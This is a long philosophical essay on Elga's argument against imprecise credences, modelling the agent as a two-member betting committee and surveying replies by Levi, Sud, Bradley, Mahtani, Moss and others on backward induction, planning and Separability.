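Under what Elga calls permissive rules, an agent whose credence in H ranges from 10% to 80% may take or leave Bet A, because it is good by some credences in the range and bad by others. The same is true of Bet B, so the agent may refuse both. Elga considers this absurd and rejects every rule that allows it, including rules by Walley, Isaac Levi and the statistician I. J. Good. The veto rule is worse by this standard, because it requires the committee to refuse both bets.

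If every choice, including declining a bet, required unanimity, the agent would often count as irrational whatever it did, because, as Roberts points out in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, many ordinary situations have no option that is best according to every probability function. The veto rule avoids this because declining needs nobody's endorsement.

Strict rules do get the agent to take the $5. Under the midpoint rule, an agent with a range of 10% to 80% bets as if its credence were 45%, the middle of the range. Bet A is then worth $3.75 and Bet B $1.25, so the agent accepts both. But Elga thinks such a rule defeats the purpose of having imprecise credences. If a ticket pays $100 when the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste, the agent would have to value it at exactly $45. Evidence too thin to support a credence of exactly 45% also seems too thin to support that price.

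Lennertz (2022) restates the problem for an agent represented by a set of probability functions. If the agent must always act on one particular function in the set, it is unclear how that function differs from the agent's precise credences. This objection has less force against a real committee, because a board could let its chair decide every bet while the other directors still disagreed with the chair.

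Elga had also claimed that an agent who follows a strict rule such as the midpoint rule bets just as if it had precise probabilities. The philosopher Sarah Moss then constructed an agent who follows the midpoint rule but bets in a way that no rational agent with precise probabilities would. Elga withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), and this correction makes the midpoint rule look worse.

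A committee of three can lose money for certain if it values each bet at the midpoint between its members' lowest and highest credences. Suppose that tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry, and that each member gives a different kind of weather 80% and the other two 10% each. The midpoint for each kind of weather is then 45%, and the three midpoints add up to 135%. A bookmaker can sell the committee a ticket on each kind of weather for 44 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if it wins. The committee spends $1.32 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Under the veto rule, the same members would pay less than 10 cents for each ticket. Low and High alone can't be exploited this way, because the midpoint of two members' credences is their average, and averaging two probability functions gives another probability function.

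Elga also conceded in the errata that the argument fails against one rule on the original list of permissive rules, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, if the agent anticipates its own later choices. In the 2010 paper, Elga considered and rejected rules that tie the decision about Bet B to the earlier decision about Bet A.

### Accepting the refusal

Elga admits he has no further argument for the main premise. He asks readers to vividly imagine an agent who turns down both bets under the stated conditions, and expects them to agree that the agent is not perfectly rational. Some of the philosophers he criticizes had already considered such cases and disagreed.

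Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, discusses a similar case. On Levi's view, a choice can be rational only if it is best according to at least one of the agent's probability functions, but the agent need not use the same function for every decision. Refusing Bet A is best by High's credences and refusing Bet B is best by Low's, so each refusal passes this test. According to Elga, Levi thinks this consequence is unavoidable if rational agents can have indeterminate probabilities. Levi also thinks that denying it would make people's probability judgments too rigid over time. The second reason has little force against Elga's example, because the offers come moments apart and the agent's opinions stay the same.

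Levi's defense depends on what a set of probabilities represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Levi separates people who have an exact credence but can't tell what it is from people whose opinion is unsettled. Someone of the first kind who refuses both bets certainly makes a mistake by their own hidden credence, since every exact credence favors at least one of the bets. Levi is interested in the second kind, who have no exact credence.

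Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, took a similar position in a 1984 book review. He had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would bet neither for nor against an event when offered odds of 1 to 2 on each side. Anyone who took both bets, risking $1 to win $2 on each, would be certain to gain $1. Seidenfeld didn't know whether refusing both was cowardly, but he was sure that "cowards may be rational". In later work, he and his colleagues distinguished sharply between choosing a whole plan at the start and making the same decisions one after another, and they did not require an agent to choose the same way in both situations.

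Suspending judgment can also be a reason to refuse bets. An agent with a sharp credence finds at least one side of any bet acceptable, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who truly suspends judgment should be able to refuse both sides. This is a good reason to refuse Bet A or Bet B when only one is on offer, but a poor reason to refuse the pair, since taking both doesn't rely on any opinion about the weather.

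Roberts takes a middle position, that imprecise credences are vague. On this view, someone who refuses both bets has definitely made at least one mistake, but there may be no fact about which refusal was mistaken. Similarly, the committee's members agree that it made exactly one mistake, but they disagree about which. High thinks it was wrong to refuse Bet B, and Low thinks it was wrong to refuse Bet A.

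### Who profits from a refused gain

The committee loses no money by refusing Bets A and B, though it would win $5 from the bookmaker if it accepted both. He could repeat the offers a hundred times without reducing the committee's fund. A committee under the any-member rule would lose $500 if he offered it the reversed bets a hundred times.

In this sense, a refused gain is not exploitation. Elga's argument doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent, however, because his premise is only that refusing both bets is worse than accepting both. The committee's members would even pay to avoid the refusal. If a broker offered to combine the two bets into one package for a fee of $4.99, both members would agree, and the broker would get nearly all of a profit that the committee could have had for nothing. (The members could also save the fee by signing a contract with one another.)

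The difference between refusing a gain and suffering a loss also depends on what the committee holds at the start. Suppose it begins with both Bet A and Bet B. Giving up Bet A amounts to taking Bet A\*, which Low vetoes, and giving up Bet B amounts to taking Bet B\*, which High vetoes. The committee therefore keeps both bets and collects $5. The same committee, under the same rule, would have earned nothing if it had started with no bets.

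The committee can also start with a sure loss. Suppose it used the any-member rule until yesterday and still holds Bets A\* and B\*, which together are certain to cost it $5. Today it adopts the veto rule, and the bookmaker offers to cancel either bet for free, one at a time. High vetoes canceling A\* because that amounts to taking Bet A, and Low vetoes canceling B\* because that amounts to taking Bet B. The committee keeps both bets and pays the bookmaker $5 whatever the weather.

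## Replies that reason backward from the later bets

When Elga's agent decides about Bet A, it knows that Bet B will follow. Several philosophers argue that an agent with imprecise credences can use this knowledge to avoid refusing both bets. The agent first works out what it would do about Bet B if it had taken Bet A, and what it would do if it hadn't. It then decides about Bet A, taking those responses as given. Decision theorists call this method backward induction.

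The agent still needs a rule for making the last choice, and whether foresight earns it the $5 depends on that rule.

### The maximin rule

An agent following the maximin rule finds each option's lowest expected value under any probability function in its set, and picks the option for which that value is highest. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a version that counts only the functions the agent considers reliable enough.

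Suppose an agent's credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. If it looks at each bet separately, it gives Bet A a score of −$5 (at 80%) and Bet B a score of −$7.50 (at 10%), so it refuses both. If it reasons backward, it considers two cases:

- **It has taken Bet A.** Keeping Bet A alone scores −$5, and adding Bet B brings a certain $5, so it would take Bet B.
- **It has refused Bet A.** Taking Bet B alone scores −$7.50, and refusing it scores zero, so it would refuse Bet B.

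Accepting Bet A therefore leads to a certain $5, and refusing it leads to nothing. The agent accepts Bet A and then Bet B.

Elga withdrew the charge against the maximin rule in the errata because of this reasoning. Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points in a long email exchange, and Sahlin and Paul Weirich had independently explained the mistake.

A committee could adopt the maximin rule by scoring each position at the lowest value any member gives it, but its members would then lose their vetoes. Once the committee held Bet A, it would add Bet B over Low's objection, because High values Bet A alone at −$5.

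### Foresight under the veto rule

Backward induction doesn't help a committee whose members keep their vetoes. Low vetoes Bet B whether or not the committee has taken Bet A, so both members can see from the start that the committee will never take Bet B. High therefore vetoes Bet A, because accepting it would leave the committee with only Bet A.

The committee ends up with nothing, as it would without foresight. Reversing the order of the bets doesn't help. High would veto Bet A once the committee held Bet B, since High values Bet B alone at $10 and both bets at $5. Low would foresee this and veto Bet B.

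The committee has no way to bind its later votes. Suppose Low could give up its veto over Bet B before the vote on Bet A, on the condition that the committee takes Bet A. Both members would then vote for Bet A, and the committee would collect its $5. If Low gave up the veto unconditionally, High would block Bet A to get Bet B alone. An ordinary promise isn't enough, because once the committee has Bet A, Low prefers to break the promise.

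Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to have this power. It is irrational to choose an option when another available option is better whatever happens, but Elga's agent never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither, because it decides on Bet A first and then on Bet B. Chandler thinks Elga therefore can't use the rule against dominated options to derive the premise that a rational agent takes at least one bet.

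### Chandler's weaker principle

Chandler also asks whether Elga's conditions are strong enough to support that premise. Elga assumes that the agent knows about both offers and that its opinion about H doesn't change. But an agent needs to know more than this to reason backward, so Chandler adds that it knows its own credences, is sure they won't change, is sure it will choose rationally about Bet B, remembers what it did about Bet A, and is sure in advance that it will remember. Adding these conditions makes the premise weaker, and according to Chandler, Elga gives no reason to insist on the original instead.

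An agent that reasons backward with the maximin rule satisfies the weaker premise whatever its range of credences. Chandler's proof has two cases. If the agent's lowest credence in H is above 40%, Bet B has positive expected value under every function in its set, so it would take Bet B after refusing Bet A. If its lowest credence is 40% or less, refusing Bet A scores at most zero. Accepting Bet A scores at least $5, because the agent can then guarantee itself $5 by also taking Bet B, and will keep Bet A alone only if that scores at least as well. The agent therefore accepts Bet A.

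More permissive rules violate even the weaker premise. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an agent to choose any option that is best according to at least one of its probability functions. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take or refuse Bet B, whatever it does about Bet A. At High's credence of 80%, accepting Bet A is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = $0, and refusing it is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = $5. The agent may therefore refuse Bet A, and it may then refuse Bet B because refusing is best at Low's credence of 10%.

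Chandler shows that two other well-known rules also fail. Maximality forbids an option only if every function ranks the same alternative above it. Interval dominance forbids an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative. Both rules permit everything that E-admissibility permits, including refusing both bets.

The veto committee also fails. Low and High will turn down both bets even if they know everything on Chandler's list about themselves and each other.

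### Paying to avoid information

In the errata, Elga points out that the maximin rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information, as Seidenfeld showed in 2004.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin, covers it, and offers the agent a bet that wins $10 if it landed heads and loses $5 if it landed tails. The bet's expected value is $2.50 under every probability function in the agent's set. Before the agent decides, a perfectly reliable forecaster who has looked at the coin offers to tell the agent for free whether the coin "matches" tomorrow's weather, where heads matches rain and tails matches dry weather. Because the coin is fair and has nothing to do with the weather, the probability of a match is one half under every function.

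If the forecaster announces a match, the coin landed heads if and only if it will rain. The agent's credence in heads then ranges from 10% to 80%, like its credence in rain, and the bet's lowest expected value is 0.1 × $10 − 0.9 × $5, or −$3.50. If the forecaster announces a mismatch, the coin landed heads if and only if it will stay dry. The credence in heads then ranges from 20% to 90%, and the lowest expected value is −$2. The agent would refuse the bet after either announcement. Reasoning backward, it expects to gain nothing if it listens and $2.50 if it bets without listening, so it would pay up to $2.50 not to listen.

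An agent with sharp credences would never do this. Low alone would decline the bet after a match and take it after a mismatch, when it would be worth $8.50, so listening is worth $4.25 to Low on average. High alone would take the bet only after a match, when it would be worth $7, so listening is worth $3.50 to High on average. Each member would therefore pay the forecaster to speak.

Under the veto rule, Low and High would together pay the forecaster to stay silent. Low would veto the bet after a match and High after a mismatch, so both would rather place the bet now and collect an expected $2.50. The maximin rule has the same problem, so this problem is not a reason to prefer the veto rule.

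In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Seamus Bradley (2018) raises what he considers a deeper objection, that the maximin rule is too precise. Some philosophers adopted imprecise credences so that an agent could suspend judgment and leave some options unranked, but the maximin rule ranks every option against every other. If the agent is offered Bet A alone, for instance, it has to refuse the bet rather than being free to take it or leave it.

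### Sud's forward-looking rule

In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) tries to preserve this freedom. Sud grants Elga that the agent must not refuse both bets and that its past choices must not affect what it may do about Bet B. But an agent deciding about Bet A can still take its future choices into account.

Sud calls a sequence of present and future choices admissible if it is best according to at least one function in the agent's set. The agent may take an action only if the action begins some admissible sequence and is not "sequence-dominated". An action is sequence-dominated if, given what the agent will later be free to do, it might lead to an inadmissible sequence and some other action could not.

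For an agent whose credence takes every value from 10% to 80%, taking Bet A alone is best below 40%, taking both bets is best between 40% and 60%, and taking Bet B alone is best above 60%. Taking neither is never best. The agent will be free to take or refuse Bet B when it arrives, so if it refuses Bet A, it might end up with neither bet. If it accepts Bet A, it will end up with Bet A alone or with both bets, and both of those sequences are admissible. The rule therefore requires the agent to accept Bet A, though it could refuse Bet A if that were the only offer.

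The rule works only if the set includes credences in the middle of the range. Low thinks Bet A alone is the best sequence and High thinks Bet B alone is, so if the set contains only their two functions, taking both bets isn't admissible. Accepting or refusing Bet A might then lead to an inadmissible sequence, so neither action is sequence-dominated, and the rule allows the committee to refuse both bets. Adding a third member with a credence of 50% would fix this. Low and High can represent the whole range when the committee decides on one bet, but not when it compares three or more plans.

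Sud proves that an agent with a full range of credences who follows this rule always completes an admissible sequence, as long as each choice is between two bets on the same proposition. Each choice has a break-even credence, which is 60% for Bet A and 40% for Bet B. Every option the rule permits is best according to one credence, which is the last break-even credence in the sequence that lies within the agent's range. Here that credence is 40%, at which Bet A is worth $5 and Bet B is worth nothing. If Bet B came first, the credence would be 60%, and the agent would have to accept Bet B.

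Sud acknowledges that the order of the offers affects which bet the agent must take, and doesn't object to this. But this dependence on order revives part of Elga's complaint about strict rules. In a sequence like this, all the agent's choices fit one exact credence, and that credence comes from the order of the bets rather than the evidence about rain.

Sud also considers an objection about twins. Suppose Annie decides about Bet A and her twin Anjali decides about Bet B, but Annie receives all the winnings and Anjali wants only for Annie to have more money. Sud's rule lets Annie refuse Bet A because the later choice isn't hers, even though the money at stake is the same as before. Sud replies that people's judgments of rationality seem to depend on who is acting, and that refusing both bets seems less irrational when two people decide.

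### A harder puzzle

Sud doubts that looking forward can solve every puzzle of this kind, and builds one with three options at each step. A game show contestant called Michael picks one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. He receives what is behind both doors. If H is true, the first three doors pay $9, $5 and $8. If it is false, they pay $5, $10 and $7. Door 4 wins $4 if H is true and loses $4 otherwise, Door 5 does the reverse, and Door 6 pays $2 either way. His total winnings are as follows, in dollars, with the amount if H is true given first:

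| First choice | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

Michael's credence in H ranges from 0% to 100%, so he may pick any door in the second round. Door 4 is best if he is confident of H, Door 5 if he is confident that H is false, and Door 6 if he is near 50%. A range of 10% to 80% also leaves all three open. But whichever door he picks in the first round, he may end up with a pair of doors that pays less than another pair whether or not H is true. Doors 1 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6, as do Doors 3 and 5, and Doors 2 and 4 pay less than Doors 3 and 6. Michael therefore can't protect himself by choosing carefully in the first round.

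Sud mentions a simpler example, which he credits to Bradley. Suppose an agent must add a $1 prize to either Bet A or Bet B, and then choose one of the bets. If it adds the prize to Bet A, it may still choose Bet B, in which case it would have done better to add the prize to Bet B. The same problem arises if it adds the prize to Bet B.

Sud concludes that the forward-looking rule answers Elga's original argument, but that Elga could repair the argument with a puzzle like Michael's. The maximin rule also withstands this puzzle, because an agent using it would pick Doors 3 and 6, which guarantee at least $9.

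### Bradley's counterexample

Bradley's paper tests Sud's rule and two others that forbid refusing both bets. On Sarah Moss's theory, an agent "identifies with" one function in its set and acts on it. The agent can change which function it identifies with, but rarely does so in the short time between Bets A and B. On Susanna Rinard's theory, it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either bet alone, but it definitely may not refuse both, because no function permits that.

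The test is a version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a marble, put it back, and draw again. The agent makes two choices before seeing either marble:

- **First draw:** a bet that wins $1 if the marble is red, or a bet that wins $1 if it is blue.
- **Second draw:** a bet that wins $1 if the marble is not blue, or a bet that wins $1 if it is not red.

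Many people find it reasonable to bet on red rather than blue, and then on not red rather than not blue, because they know that the chances of red and not red are one third and two thirds. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. No single credence in blue supports both preferences if they are strict, because the first requires a credence below one third and the second requires one above it.

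All three theories forbid refusing both of Elga's bets because no single function recommends doing so. For the same reason, they can't support a strict preference for the two bets with known chances. An agent with a credence of exactly one third in blue would be indifferent in both choices and might happen to pick those bets. But Bradley points out that a tiny bonus on the blue bet would make that agent switch, whereas someone averse to ambiguity would still choose red.

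The maximin rule passes this test because the lowest expected value is one third for red but zero for blue, and two thirds for not red but one third for not blue, so it requires the choices that the other rules can't explain.

How much this counts against the three theories depends on whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Bradley admits he has no decisive argument that it is, but he thinks defenders of imprecise credences would undermine their own case by denying it, since they often use Ellsberg's problem to motivate their view. He also allows that they might treat the two problems differently, because Elga's bets both depend on the same event while the urn bets depend on separate draws. No theory of sharp credences passes the test either.

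Bradley and Katie Steele suggest a more lenient standard for Elga's problem, under which a decision rule fails only if it requires the agent to end up worse off for certain. E-admissibility meets this standard because it permits refusing both bets without requiring it. The veto rule fails because it requires the committee to refuse both.

### Does backward induction add a new principle?

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo, who agrees with Elga that credences should be sharp, posted a summary of the 2010 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the discussion, Michael St Jules argued that an agent with imprecise credences should accept Bet A to rule out refusing both bets. If the agent refuses Bet A and can't guarantee that it will take Bet B, it might end up with neither. Accepting Bet A therefore turns out better than refusing it in some cases, and in the rest the agent can't compare the results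 of accepting and refusing. St Jules concluded that the agent can ignore the cases it can't compare and accept Bet A.

Grilo asked whether imprecise credences weren't supposed to leave Bet A optional. St Jules answered that they do when Bet A is the only decision, but not necessarily when Bet B will follow. He added that backward induction requires no commitment from the agent, and that people with sharp credences should use it too.

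Grilo replied with an objection drafted with the AI model Claude. Accepting Bet A is clearly better only if the agent would take Bet B after accepting Bet A and refuse it after refusing Bet A. With Low's and High's credences, accepting Bet A instead of refusing it changes the expected result by these amounts, in dollars:

| What the agent will do about Bet B | Change by Low's credence | Change by High's credence |
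|---|---|---|
| Refuse it in either case | +12.50 | −5 |
| Take it in either case | +12.50 | −5 |
| Take it only after accepting Bet A | +5 | +5 |
| Take it only after refusing Bet A | +20 | −15 |

The objection is right that Low and High both favor accepting Bet A in only one of the four cases. An agent using the maximin rule knows that it is in that case. A veto committee knows that it will refuse Bet B either way, so High objects to accepting Bet A. An agent with a permissive rule may not know what it will do, so it can't exclude any of the four cases, and St Jules's argument needs only this uncertainty to start. The argument's weak step is ignoring the other three cases. By High's credence, accepting Bet A loses money in each of them, and an agent that takes High's function seriously needs a reason to ignore those losses.

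Another part of the objection is that backward induction never requires an agent with sharp credences to change its verdict on a single bet, because Bet A is worth the same to that agent whatever it will do about Bet B. An agent with a permissive rule, by contrast, is no longer free to refuse Bet A once it learns that Bet B is coming. St Jules can consistently accept this, but then the agent is following a further principle about avoiding bad sequences, much like Sud's, which doesn't follow from backward induction alone.

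Another participant, simon, cited a 1988 theorem by Peter Hammond. Hammond required that an agent's choices depend only on the available consequences, that it carry out the plan it favored at the start, and that it choose at each later point as if the decision began there. An agent that meets these conditions in every possible sequence of decisions must choose as if it had one sharp probability function. Defenders of imprecise credences must therefore reject at least one of the conditions. The veto committee violates the second, because both members would vote at the start for a plan to take both bets, but Low would then block Bet B.

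## Replies that tie later choices to earlier ones

An agent could let what it did about Bet A affect its choice about Bet B, whereas backward induction lets the prospect of Bet B affect the choice about Bet A. Elga considers three rules that do this, called narrowing, planning and the sequence rule. Each forbids refusing both bets, but leaves an agent with imprecise credences free to take or refuse Bet B when it is the only bet offered. Elga wants any acceptable rule to do both, but argues that these three fail for other reasons.

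### Narrowing

Under the narrowing rule, an agent's credences become more precise when it acts, because it discards every probability function according to which the action was a mistake. Suppose its credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. Refusing Bet A makes sense only at 60% or above, so if the agent refuses, its range shrinks to 60% to 80%. Bet B then has an expected value between $5 and $10, so the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts Bet A instead, its range shrinks to 10% to 60%. It may then keep Bet A alone or also accept Bet B, which would guarantee a total gain of $5.

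A committee can follow this rule by expelling members who disagree with its decisions. High vetoes Bet A, so the committee refuses it and expels Low, who wanted it. High, the only member left, then accepts Bet B. If the bookmaker had started with Bet B, Low would have vetoed it, the committee would have expelled High, and Low would have accepted Bet A.

At least one member always remains, because a member who blocks a bet stays and nobody has to leave if everyone endorses it. Anyone who remains agrees with every decision so far, so the committee can't accept a sure loss or refuse a sure gain. But it doesn't collect the certain $5, and it ends up with one bet, which the expelled member thinks is bad.

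Elga objects that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't change its opinion about the weather without new evidence. Suppose someone's credence in rain is so imprecise that they may reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. Under the narrowing rule, they become confident of rain if they put on the poncho and of dry weather if they put on the jacket, even though they have learned only what they are wearing.

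A real board could expel Low without changing anyone's opinion. But it would still be ignoring Low's 10% estimate for a reason unrelated to the weather, and a trivial vote could have large effects. Suppose a bookmaker who expects a dry day offers a tiny version of Bet A, which loses one cent if H is true and wins 1.5 cents otherwise. High vetoes it, and the committee expels Low. The bookmaker can then charge the committee $79 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, although Low would have valued the ticket at $10.

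The committee can follow this rule using only its list of current members, without a record of its past bets.

### Planning and sequences

Under the planning rule, the agent's credences stay as they were. Whenever the agent acts, it plans later actions that fit the one it has just taken, and it follows the plan unless something unforeseen happens. An agent that refuses Bet A therefore plans to accept Bet B. Elga credits the idea to Tom Dougherty, who described it without endorsing it.

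A planning committee records its plans and must follow them. When High vetoes Bet A, the committee records that it will accept Bet B. Low is still a member and still values Bet B at −$7.50, but the plan prevents Low from vetoing it.

Under the sequence rule, an agent can rationally refuse either Bet A or Bet B, but not both in sequence. A committee can follow this rule without a plan, but it needs a list of its past decisions and an auditor who can object to the pair of refusals without objecting to either one alone.

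Elga adapted the sequence rule partly from a proposal by Caspar Hare and partly from Caprice, a rule that Brian Weatherson defended. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson judged earlier rules for imprecise credences incoherent and proposed a more modest one. Caprice resembles Levi's rule, but Mahtani (2016) points out in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that Weatherson applies the test to sets of decisions, so one function has to support all of them together.

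In a committee, this means that at least one member must endorse the whole list of decisions. Neither Low nor High would endorse refusing both bets or accepting both. A strict version of Caprice therefore forbids them to take the certain $5 from accepting both, although both prefer it to nothing. As with Sud's rule, adding a member with a credence of 50% would fix this.

For separate bets whose values add, Caprice and narrowing rule out exactly the same series of choices. If a committee expels everyone who disagrees with any of its decisions, the remaining members are those who would approve the whole series. The two rules differ in that narrowing changes the agent's credences, while Caprice leaves them the same.

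*Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) uses Caprice and a rule called Randomize to connect an indeterminate state of mind to action. Williams wants to make sense of people who are disposed to respond to the same choice in different ways.

### Sally and the missing difference

Elga's objection to the planning and sequence rules concerns Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. Suppose a bookmaker offers her Bet B, either after she has refused Bet A or as the only offer. In both cases, accepting wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't, refusing leaves her money as it was, and her opinion about rain is the same. Elga concludes that rationality can't require different things of her in the two cases. Yet under the planning rule, she may refuse Bet B if it is the only offer, but not if she has already refused Bet A.

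One might reply that refusing Bet B would break Sally's plan. Elga answers that if she minds breaking it, because she would feel guilty or because it takes effort, then she cares about something besides money, which the description of the case rules out. If she doesn't mind, it is hard to see why the plan should count against refusing. Elga finds the bare claim that rational people don't break plans no more plausible than the claim that they don't break mirrors.

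The sequence rule seems to avoid the objection, since it permits the act of refusing Bet B in both cases. But it also requires a perfectly rational agent to avoid irrational sequences. If Sally has refused Bet A, she can remain perfectly rational only by accepting Bet B, so the rule still demands different things of her. (The 2010 paper accidentally swaps the two cases in this passage. Elga corrected the swap in the errata, which don't mention a similar slip at the end of the argument against planning.)

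Mahtani mentions the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's complaint that Elga switches between treating the agent's responses to the two bets as one action and as two. If they are one action, comparing it with a decision about Bet B alone proves little. But Sally decides about Bet B after she has finished deciding about Bet A, and she can still ask what to do next.

### Whether only the future matters

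The Sally objection rests on the premise that an agent's past decisions have no bearing on what it is rational to choose now. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, calls this premise "Separability", a name taken from Edward McClennen, who did not endorse the premise. An agent that accepts Separability treats each decision as if its life began at that moment, with whatever money, bets and beliefs it has.

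Separability causes no problem in Elga's case for an agent with sharp credences. The values of the bets add, so making the better choice about each bet also gives the agent the best combination. But if an agent with imprecise credences may refuse Bet B when that is the only offer, then by Separability it may also refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. It is then sure to avoid refusing both only if it must accept Bet A, as the maximin rule and Sud's forward-looking rule require when Bet B will follow. Anyone who thinks the agent may refuse Bet A, but not both bets, must therefore reject Separability or find some difference in Sally's present situation between being offered only Bet B and being offered Bet B after refusing Bet A.

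The bets she holds might provide such a difference. An agent using the maximin rule takes Bet B if it already holds Bet A but refuses it otherwise. Mahtani argues that these are different choices, because Bet B is safe for an agent that holds Bet A and risky for one that doesn't. This is a good defense of the maximin rule, but it doesn't apply to Sally, who refused Bet A and holds no bets.

Another possible reply is to count "refusing Bet B after refusing Bet A" as a different option from merely refusing Bet B. Bradley rejects this because the two options differ only in their history, and given Separability, a difference in history can't justify preferring one to the other.

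Under narrowing, refusing Bet A would change Sally's present state, because her credence would then range from 60% to 80%. Narrowing is therefore compatible with Separability, and Elga needs a separate objection, that Sally would be changing her opinion without evidence.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They use "Retrospective Rationality" for the requirement that an agent's choices never add up to something worse than another series it could have chosen. They consider this requirement useless to someone deciding what to do now. That would be a good reply if Bet B came as a surprise, but Elga's agent knows about both offers and can foresee the problem.

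Bradley and Steele also say that the agent's decision about Bet B may depend on what it did about Bet A. They are right about an agent that uses the maximin rule and has accepted Bet A, but an agent that has refused Bet A holds no bet that could affect its decision about Bet B.

Separability is most convincing once Sally has refused Bet A and can no longer get the certain $5. Accepting Bet B would then give her a gamble that could lose $10 and, by Low's credences, would lose $7.50 on average. The planning and sequence rules require her to accept it just to avoid a pair of choices worse than one that is no longer available.

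Separability becomes a problem when one considers both decisions together. If Sally refuses both bets, she gives up money she knew she could have had. Yet if she was free to refuse Bet A, and Bet A is now irrelevant, she made no mistake at any point. One can accept this result, as Levi does, or hold that her mistake lies in the pair of refusals, as the sequence rule implies. Elga's premise that only future consequences matter doesn't refute either position without the further premise that refusing both bets is irrational.

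### Resolute choice

Some philosophers reject Separability for everyone. David Gauthier and McClennen defended "resolute choice", on which a rational agent must sometimes follow a plan even when doing so doesn't serve its desires at the time. They point to situations where people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't.

Low and High are in such a situation, since both would vote at the start for a plan to take both bets. A resolute committee writes that plan down and keeps to it, even when Low would rather stop at Bet A, so it collects its $5. A committee under Elga's planning rule may do worse, because its members don't have to agree on a plan before they vote on Bet A. High can veto Bet A, and the resulting plan then commits them to Bet B alone.

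Critics object that resolute choice treats plans as worth following for their own sake. If a plan is only a way to get something, it is hard to see why someone should follow it when abandoning it would get them more. The objection goes back to J. J. C. Smart, who accused rule utilitarians of "rule-worship" because they would obey a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Michael Bratman applied this charge to resolute choice. Elga finds Bratman's objection convincing, while Laura DeHelian and McClennen have replied to it.

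Low can make this complaint, since Low expects finishing the plan to lose $7.50. But High expects the committee to gain $10 by adding Bet B to Bet A, so the committee has no settled preference for breaking the plan. The charge of plan-worship is stronger against an agent that has one clear opinion and chooses against it. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whom Bradley quotes, doubt that such a choice makes sense. They argue that if someone cares about honoring past commitments, their preferences should already reflect that.

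Mahtani cites Bratman's view that a rational agent keeps an intention by default, as long as its assessment of the reasons for forming that intention stays the same. This view supports keeping the plan in Elga's case, where neither Low nor High learns anything between the bets.

A plan also helps only with offers the agent foresaw. Bradley discusses Martin Peterson's objection that an agent can run into the same trouble through unforeseen offers. A committee that didn't expect Bet B, for example, would have no plan for it, although Elga's agent does know what offers are coming. Bradley gives the objection little weight, because it is unclear why anyone should expect consistency from an agent that lacks this knowledge.

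### Acting on one member's view

In Moss's theory, an agent acts on the function it identifies with. A committee can follow this theory by appointing a chair whose opinion decides every bet. The committee refuses Bet A and accepts Bet B if High is the chair, and does the reverse if Low is.

This resembles narrowing, but Low stays on the committee when High takes the chair. The members' credences still run from 10% to 80%, so nobody has changed an opinion about the weather without evidence. The theory also avoids the Sally objection, because if Sally identifies with High's function, she accepts Bet B whether or not anyone offered her Bet A. The committee only has to remember who is in the chair.

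However, the chair can change between the two offers. Moss describes cases with the same structure as Elga's in which refusing both offers doesn't seem irrational, because the agent "genuinely changes her mind". Mahtani says that in such cases, a good deal of time typically passes between the two decisions and the agent shows signs of psychological effort. Mahtani accepts Moss's judgment about these cases, but notes that one can set up Elga's case without these features. The bookmaker offers the bets moments apart, and the agent has little reason to agonize over whether it will rain.

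A change of chair can make the committee lose money, not just refuse a gain, because a bookmaker can sell it a bet when High is chair and buy the bet back for less when Low is. A defender of Moss's theory therefore has to say when a change of mind excuses a sure loss.

Bradley raises a different objection to both Moss's view and the one Williams seems to favor, on which making a choice causes the agent to discard the functions that disagree with it. On either view, an agent can never choose an option that every function ranks second. Low and High each rank taking both bets second, so neither, as chair, would choose this compromise, though both find it acceptable. Bradley also thinks a small decision shouldn't require so large a change of mind.

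### Unstable betting

Mahtani indirectly defends planning and the sequence rule by arguing that the replies from foresight misdescribe people with imprecise credences. Suppose someone can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day. They would gladly pay one cent and would never pay 99 cents, but they waver at 45 cents. If pressed, they decide on a whim and could easily have decided the other way. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, and thinks such "unstable betting behaviour" is typical of imprecise credences. Someone with a sharp credence of 50% wavers only at 50 cents, while someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% wavers at every price between 10 and 80 cents.

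Someone who has refused Bet A and is considering Bet B must decide whether to risk $10 for a return of $25, which is like paying 40 cents for the $1 ticket. That price is well inside the range, so this person can't predict the decision in advance, but backward induction with the maximin rule requires such a prediction. Mahtani therefore asks for a rule that allows for unstable betting and still makes it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets.

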